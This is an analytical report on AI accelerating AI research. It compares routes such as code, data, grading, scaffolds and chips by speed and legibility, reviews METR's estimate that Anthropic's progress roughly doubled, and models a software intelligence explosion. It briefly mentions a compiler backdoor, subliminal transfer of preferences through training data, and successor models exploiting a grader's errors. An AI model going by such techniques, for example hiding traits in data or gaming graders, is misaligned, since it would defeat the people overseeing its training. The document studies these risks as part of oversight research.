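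Even code is less transparent than it looks. Ken Thompson's corrupted compiler, for example, could insert a back door that appeared nowhere in the source code. Gong and colleagues describe a similar problem in chip circuits, where an automatic repair passes every test of what the circuit computes but weakens a rule about who may access the data. Any later chip that reuses the circuit inherits the flaw.

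Reading a million training examples at 30 seconds each would take a person more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years. Even then, the reader might not predict their effect, because subliminal learning can pass a teacher model's preferences to a student through lists of harmless-looking numbers. Researchers can test whether certain examples caused an effect by removing them and training again, but few could afford to do this with a leading model.

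A change in a grader's scores is hard to interpret because both the answers it receives and the standard it applies may have changed. Gong and colleagues suggest having the old and new graders score the same answers, which isolates the change in the standard. An unwanted habit in a model's weights may be spread across many numbers and may come from any of several stages of training, and trying to remove it may damage useful skills.

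Tracing can fail for plain text too. An agent may turn a workaround that was safe in one situation into a general skill without recording that situation. Later agents then use the skill with no record of where it came from. Timing can also mislead, since a fault that testers first notice after an update may predate it.

### How well people check AI-written code

Code is among the easiest kinds of change to read, but someone still has to read it. If engineers used to spend an hour a day reading their colleagues' changes and everyone now merges eight times as much code, reading it all would take eight hours a day. Anthropic ran into this review bottleneck. One employee described days when everything breaks, adding, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

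Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, all of which skilled engineers had missed. Judging the reviewer also requires the number of false alarms, because a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug.

On public projects, much agent-written code gets no recorded review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that 61 per cent had no recorded review and that 59 per cent of the rest had only AI reviewers.

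In projects that received both agent-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the agents' changes and 31 per cent of the human ones. About 26 per cent of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI, such as an order to fix a failed test, compared with 2 per cent on human changes. The rest included remarks as brief as "thanks", so there was probably little careful human review in either case.

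AI-written code also seems to need slightly more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code. This adds little to reviewers' work compared with an eightfold rise in volume.

Reviewers also have to understand what they read. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested code comprehension with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat model, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers then gave each participant a surprise test, which was to find four errors planted in each of their own programs and five in a ready-made version of the third.

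| Program | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5 per cent | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the model | 80.0 per cent | 2 min 33 s |
| Not seen before | 66.9 per cent | 4 min 8 s |

Using the model cut the average writing time from nearly 25 minutes to less than 15 and added only half a minute of checking, but participants missed a fifth of the errors instead of about a ninth. An engineer who reviews code that an agent wrote overnight is probably closer to the last row, where people missed a third. The programs were tiny and participants checked them in the same session, so the experiment can't show how well people keep understanding a large system over months.

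Other small studies mostly agree. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque, 2025) found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot helped students finish tasks in an existing codebase without helping them understand it. The students who understood it best reviewed what they had written 4.7 times as often as the others. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar library. Those who had AI help did worse on a quiz afterwards, especially if they let the AI write the code. A study of 21 people, however, found no major difference.

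### A circuit that its designer could not explain

In the 1990s, an experiment at the University of Sussex showed how illegible even a tiny circuit can be. Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. (This is not the Thompson of the compiler attack.) The circuit ran on a chip that anyone can rewire by loading a list of settings:

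1. A program made 50 random lists of 1,800 settings, each specifying a circuit of up to 100 cells.
2. It loaded each list onto the real chip, played both tones and measured the output.
3. It gave higher scores to circuits whose average output voltage differed more between the tones.
4. It combined and randomly altered the better lists to make the next 50, and repeated the process.

After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, although its cells reacted tens of thousands of times too fast to time the tones by themselves.

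Only 32 cells mattered, and several of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held those unconnected cells at a constant value. They may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

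Later work found that the circuit went completely still during each pulse of the tone, but when the pulse ended it responded according to how long the pulse had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips behaved the same way, and Thompson never identified the physical effect that kept the time. But people can sometimes put limits on what a system will do without knowing how it works. Thompson could show that every pulse returned the circuit to the same known state, which made a sudden failure after long use unlikely.

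Nobody could predict what the evolved circuit would do from its 1,800 settings, even though all of them could be read. Engineers normally keep designs predictable by dividing them into parts and restricting how the parts affect one another. These rules also let ordinary software check much of a design, but they can make it less efficient. Thompson believed that the evolved circuit needed much less silicon than a conventional one, and a search that rewards only performance will favor designs that break the rules whenever that improves performance.

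### The seven routes side by side

The latencies below build on estimates by Davidson and colleagues, including days to months for fine-tuning. Everything in the gain column is a guess.

| Route | Latency | Gain (guesses) | Legibility | Remaining human step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Days until first use; 3 months or more until a new model | Below one on any given chip; new chips create new room | High for each change, but there are many | Choosing what to speed up; reviewing |
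| Architectures and algorithms | 4 to 12 months, with larger trials (guess) | Unknown; above one if AI finds ideas that grow with scale | Easy to read, hard to predict at full size | Choosing which ideas get a large run |
| Data | Days to months for fine-tuning; 3 months or more for pretraining | Below one without a verifier or outside information | Low | Choosing sources and proportions |
| Grading | Days to months | Below one; negative if the successor exploits the grader's errors | Low for bare scores, better with rubrics | Writing principles; auditing decisions |
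| Scaffolds | Minutes, or hours with tests | Below one while the weights stay fixed | Fairly high, but falls as edits pile up | Setting the goal and the tests |
| Chips | 2 to 3 years for a new design (guess); longer with a new factory | Below one today; above one if AI and robots do all the work | Fairly high under normal design rules | Approving designs; nearly all physical work |
| Direct training of successors | Hours for small models; 3 months or more for a leading one (guess) | Unknown; depends on research judgment | Lowest, because it combines the others and ends in weights | Choosing goals, compute and evaluations |

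The guess about scaffolds has the most evidence behind it. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, most of the experienced agents' lead had disappeared after 200 rounds. The guess about chips follows Davidson and colleagues. They estimate about a 50 per cent chance that software improvement alone would sustain acceleration once AI runs it, compared with 65 and 80 per cent for the two chip loops. If software researchers double their efforts, the next idea may be more than twice as hard to find.

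### Are faster routes harder to read?

The table shows no consistent trade-off between speed and legibility. Scaffolds are the fastest route and among the easiest to read, while chips are the slowest and also fairly legible. Data and grading fall between them in speed but are much harder to read than either, because their effects end up in a model's weights.

Loops of similar speed can differ in legibility. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours, and anyone could compare each agent's code with its parent's. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on real users' sessions. It reports producing a new version of the weights every five hours, but nobody can read what changed between versions.

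Speed makes checking harder because changes pile up. If an agent proposes 1,000 scaffold edits overnight and each takes five minutes to read, one person needs about two working weeks to read them all. Waiting for a reviewer also slows a fast loop proportionally more. A one-day review adds 14 per cent to a weekly cycle but only 0.2 per cent to an 18-month one, so companies will be most tempted to drop human review where the loop is fastest.

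People could limit their reading to the edits that pass the automatic tests. AIDE² accepted seven of the 99 rewrites in its main run, few enough for one person to study closely. The resulting scaffold was still hard to interpret, because a reader also has to work out how the accepted edits affect one another.

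## How much AI has already sped up AI development

Nobody has measured what each route adds, but several groups have tried to measure the combined effect of AI help. Their results range from a 20 per cent slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, partly because some measure how fast people finish tasks, others how much researchers get done, and others how fast a company's models improve.

Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code, and an agent makes the coding five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the researcher then works about 1.7 times as fast overall. The company's models won't improve 1.7 times as fast, because the researcher still has the same number of chips for experiments.

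AI also changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken much longer without AI, but it matters little to the project. METR therefore distinguishes speed from value, meaning how much more useful work a person produces.

### Developer trials

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who could use AI on some tasks but not on others. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI slowed the developers down by 20 per cent. The developers overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average, so they believed it had made them faster.

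That trial was small and is now old. METR began another in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but Becker and colleagues consider its data unreliable. Many more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helped these developers most, the new trial understates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. Some developers also ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

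### What staff report

Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they measure only what people believe.

| Who answered | When | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users of AI at Anthropic | Late 2025 | 2 times (median), over 3 times (mean) |
| 349 technical workers surveyed by METR | February to April 2026 | 3 times for speed, 1.4 to 2 times for value (medians) |
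| Anthropic staff, about Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4 times |
| Anthropic staff, about their best internal model | October 2026 | 12 times (average) |

METR's survey found the gap between speed and value that we would expect from the dashboard example. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures of value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed answered, so the sample may not be typical.

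Anthropic's surveys have been cruder. The figures for late 2025, quoted with some disbelief in *wunan's Shortform*, come from fewer than 20 people. METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In the October poll, staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR called the result very loose evidence.

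It is also unclear what a fourfold speed-up means. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests a strict reading in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026). On this reading, AI would have to help Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and guessed the true factor was about 1.55.

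Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the eightfold rise in merged code, which Anthropic itself says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents make researchers more than twice as productive if each line of code is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, looks at the models instead of the staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, and their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models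 but did not try the models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Most of the published evidence comes from one index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

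| Analysis | New rate as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and METR said that most of these fit the data about equally well. The public data are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

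The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and no change in the trend. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. There may also have been both a jump and a lasting change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well.

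Even if AI development has sped up, AI may not be the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause.

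nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a different cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This fits the timing well, and it shows that a doubling can happen without much help from agents. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration might answer the objection, but outsiders cannot read them.

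METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions matter because Anthropic has been more cautious in public than in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

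METR also reports that AI working alone cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". So far, AI has sped up development mainly by helping people.

### Labour, chips and progress

To get from faster researchers to faster progress, economists use a production function, a formula for how much output a given mixture of inputs yields. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes one from Greenblatt:

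rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. The exponents show how much each input matters. Increasing labour alone brings diminishing returns, because more ideas have to share the same chips.

| Labour | Experiment compute | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Unchanged | 3.5 times as fast |
| Unchanged | 10 times | 2.8 times as fast |
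| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times as fast |

If every researcher became 1.7 times as productive, like the one in the coding example, software would improve only about 1.3 times as fast with the same chips. Overall progress would speed up by even less, since part of it comes from larger training runs. If software had supplied half of the growth in effective compute, the fivefold speed-up in coding would make effective compute grow only about 1.16 times as fast.

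### How much faster are Anthropic's researchers?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, runs this calculation backwards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubled rate of progress and asks how much labour it must have taken:

1. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so better methods must supply all of the extra growth in effective compute. If they used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses 2 to 3.
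2. Labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so each has an exponent of 0.5. With compute growing as before, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and growth in compute used to make up for this, but only at the old pace. After months at the new pace, the labour speed-up must be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

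Cotra stresses that the last figure is very uncertain. It means that each researcher in effect has ten days for every calendar day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers. The October poll's average of 12 is close, but METR considers the poll very loose evidence, so it does little to confirm the estimate. Greenblatt's guess a few months earlier was 1.55, so informed estimates can differ widely, even allowing for better models since then.

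Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In the simplest case, AI triples the researchers' productivity, the company triples their experiment compute, and software progress triples because 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3. Without extra compute, tripling progress would need 7.4 times the labour. Tadepalli then splits the credit in proportion to the exponents. If METR's 80 per cent is really due to faster labour and extra experiment compute together, labour's part is 0.55 × 80 = 44 per cent and compute's is 36 per cent.

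Cotra and Tadepalli disagree about whether Anthropic's experiment compute has been growing faster than before. Cotra assumes that it has not, while Tadepalli assumes that it has kept pace with the researchers' productivity. METR's statement about training compute does not settle this, because experiments use a separate budget. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, one Anthropic researcher told METR that they were no longer bottlenecked on code, only on ideas and compute. This is some evidence that extra chips would have been worth buying, but it does not show that Anthropic bought them.

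Tadepalli's simplest case also assumes that each additional chip costs the company the same. But the company may have to take chips for experiments away from training or serving customers. Barlark reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI's share would return to 80 per cent if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling.

Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the acceleration from the extra chips as well as from the extra labour. The 44 per cent figure is an estimate of only the share that came directly from faster labour. Tadepalli's number is more useful for judging a limit on experiment compute, a policy that Tadepalli thinks the result supports.

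The distinction affects Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold.

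### Dividing the total among the routes

METR gives no figures for separate stages of training. A benchmark index cannot provide them either, because better data, a better learning rule and a better grader all raise the same score. Chips are the easiest route to discount, because faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration and Anthropic has not reported a finished chip of its own.

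The software routes are much harder to separate. Suppose better data alone would speed up progress by 20 per cent and faster code alone by 10 per cent, but both together by 40 per cent, because faster code lets the team test more mixtures of data. The extra 10 points depend on both routes, so any way of dividing them is a convention. Gains can also overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found with earlier innovations.

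Researchers could not reliably separate the causes of software progress even before AI contributed to it. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The paper also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

A company could estimate the speedup better using records it probably already keeps. For each change it adopts, it would need to know the compute multiplier, the route, and how much of the proposing, building and testing AI had done. Monthly figures for experiment compute would show whether Cotra's or Tadepalli's assumption is more accurate. The company could then train small models with and without the AI-made changes from one route, and repeat this for combinations of routes.

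Such records still wouldn't show what people would have achieved without AI. A company could estimate that by choosing projects at random and withholding AI from one kind of work on them, such as preparing data, while allowing it for everything else. The experiment would be expensive, and METR's second developer trial suggests that many researchers would refuse to take part.

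## Whether the software routes could keep accelerating without more chips

A company can adopt better software within days or months, but it may wait years for better chips. Some forecasts of very fast AI progress therefore start from a software-only explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The argument has three premises:

1. AI can do the work of AI researchers.
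2. Better software gives a company more AI labour, or better AI labour, on the same chips.
3. Ideas get harder to find slowly enough that each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last.

The first premise is already partly true. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic on the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. But the full argument requires AI to do nearly all of the work, including choosing what to investigate.

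For the second premise, Chan and colleagues estimate how much labour a company's chips could supply. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Software that did the same work with half the compute would double that number. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research.

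### The growth model

The third premise is about rates, so economists express it as a formula. If A is the efficiency of a company's software and R is its research effort, then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress. It is usually below one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

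If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort R rises in proportion to efficiency A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above one and slows down if r is below one. Each doubling of research effort leads to r doublings of efficiency, which supply r doublings of research effort.

With β = 1, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 23 per cent more if r is 0.7. The first doubling in the table takes eight months.

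| r | First doubling | Second | Tenth | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8 months | 7.0 months | 2.3 months | 46 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 80 months |
| 0.7 | 8 months | 9.8 months | 52 months | 242 months |

In the top row, an endless series of doublings takes about 62 months, so the formula predicts infinite efficiency after about five years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The formula can still describe part of the path, as exponential growth describes a population before it runs out of food. Ord also shows that the infinity comes from the particular formula. If the growth rate rose only with the logarithm of A, growth would stay faster than exponential, but A would be finite at every date.

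### Estimates of r

Over a period of steady progress, r is roughly the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of research input. If input doubled four times while efficiency doubled five times, r is 1.25. Both quantities are hard to measure.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in three fields of AI. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess in 2024. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden) relies on computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these estimates and adds one that compares the efficiency of running AI models with the growth of AI companies' staff.

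| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central values are above one, but only the range for language models excludes values below it. That range is less certain than it looks. It relies on a count of papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that transformers took from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count that included academic research would probably show slower growth in research effort, which would raise r. On the other hand, compute grew quickly throughout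 the period. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the progress credited to research may have come from the extra chips, or been possible only because of them, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r with compute counted as a research input. Each year, OpenAI's compute spending had been growing about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field grew threefold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, these figures give an r of about 0.96.

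Tadepalli splits the basic model's A into efficiency, which is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. The basic model implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In the two-part model, an explosion needs both kinds of progress, because people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't perform if only efficiency improves, and the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks if only capability does.

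Each kind of progress has its own version of r. It is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22) for capability, which Tadepalli estimates from the growing length of tasks that AI can complete. Both values exceeded one in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 per cent probability, since the data are poor and the model leaves out experiment compute.

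Almost half of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving. The estimates used in the calculation range from 9 per cent to more than threefold a year. The lowest, which follows Gundlach and colleagues, counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, so it is probably too low for a company that already has a lot of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for other kinds.

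Small differences in inputs change the forecast a lot. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, software progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas most models assume that it less than doubles the pace. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

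### Can labour replace experiments?

The main objection is that testing ideas requires chips. Twenty million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose salaries rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute. If a company minimising its costs then uses about 20 per cent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it uses only 5 per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5. At zero, the two inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

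A common formula for research effort, with equal weights on the two inputs, is

R = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

This becomes the simpler formula that Cotra and Tadepalli used for Anthropic, in which each input has a fixed exponent, when the elasticity is one. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
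|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below one, adding labour without more chips can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. The feedback loop must then fade unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves. But if the elasticity is only slightly below one, the ceiling may be high enough to allow a few years of extraordinary progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) finds that, at an elasticity of 0.83, unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

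*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the paper measures how far the companies shifted towards compute in response. The estimate is 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes.

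A second economic model takes the useful input to be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI model. Compute got cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell, so each of these experiments became more expensive. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

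Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no data on most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, from above one to below it, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way.

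Work published in 2026 hasn't settled whether the software routes could keep accelerating without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Ho and Whitfill take an elasticity of one as a baseline and give compute a weight of two-thirds. Only a third of each doubling of AI labour then counts as extra research effort, so every estimate of r has to be divided by three, which lowers the highest from 1.89 to 0.63.

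Those who expect an explosion reply, among other things, that better software reduces the compute experiments need. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can repeat last year's experiments with half the compute. This argument holds if those experiments remain informative, but not if a convincing test has to use, say, a tenth as much compute as the company's largest run, because the largest run will still use as many chips as the company can spare.

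Another reply is that AI could choose experiments better. In Sherburn's comparison, the best model needed less than half as much experiment compute as the best human expert. A single improvement of that size would raise the limit that a fixed number of chips puts on progress, but wouldn't remove it. For the loop to continue, each generation of AI would have to choose experiments better than the last, so that the same chips kept producing more progress.

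If researchers could predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second model and find that a fixed improvement in prediction also doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep improving these predictions. So far, small runs have not reliably shown which architectures work at full size.

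### Where the routes would stall

A shortage of experiment compute would most hinder the search for architectures and learning algorithms, tests of pretraining data, and any attempt by a model to train a leading successor. It would hinder work on kernels and scaffolds much less, since an agent can test changes to them without a large training run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) predicts that agents will do well at improving prompts and scaffolds, where trying an idea takes few resources, but struggle with pretraining.

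Training time limits every route that works through new pretrained weights. In the table for r = 1.2, the tenth doubling takes 2.3 months, but a leading training run takes about three. A company could shorten the run with more efficient methods, but any efficiency it uses to finish sooner can't also go toward making the model better. It could also keep improving one model through post-training, so the routes through grading and post-training data would be less affected. Scaffolds and faster code for running models don't have to wait for a training run.

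Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a definite date unless the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero. But growth can still be very fast if that time stays the same. Suppose each generation takes three months, and four successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, efficiency has risen 1,024-fold. Even so, some research has to happen in sequence. Ho and Whitfill note that the basic formula implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, which is impossible however brilliant they are.

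The data and grading routes work less well on tasks whose results are hard to check. AI research is fairly easy to check, because an agent can measure a model's loss or running time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research for progress to accelerate. AI could quickly get better at designing efficient AI while its legal advice or medical judgment improved slowly, although a discovery such as a much faster way of learning from experience could speed up progress in those areas too.

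Scarce real-world data is a separate problem that mainly affects the data route, since even a perfect verifier cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Chan and colleagues say that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Model-written problems can fill the gap in mathematics and programming, but progress in biology, for example, may depend on slow and expensive experiments. The shortage would matter more if past software progress came mostly from better data, as some researchers believe. A company can gain only once from filtering bad text out of its pretraining data, for instance.

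Weak research judgment would mainly hold back architectures and direct training. Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of how much. If people have to do a tenth of research tasks and nothing can substitute for those tasks, unlimited AI labour makes research at most ten times as fast. With the elasticity between tasks that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times, because plentiful work on the other tasks partly makes up for the shortage. For research to keep accelerating, the share of tasks that people do therefore has to keep shrinking. The model also treats better-than-human judgment as more output on the same task, so it doesn't account for ideas that AI with excellent research taste might find and no amount of ordinary work could.

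Physical limits eventually constrain every route. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient (10⁶ to 10¹⁶) before reaching those limits. In a comment on the paper, one of the two calls these estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the range should be wider. Kernels will reach their limit, the chip's peak speed, much sooner.

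### How much progress in a year?

Davidson and Houlden give the most specific forecast: about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They define a year of progress as the amount that chips and software combined have recently produced in a year, although software alone would have to produce it in this scenario.

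Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year and training efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has been growing about 13-fold a year. To keep up that pace without more chips, software would have to supply all of the growth, a factor of roughly 2,500 over three years and more than 100 billion over ten. If the lower estimates of software's limits are right, it might reach them before then.

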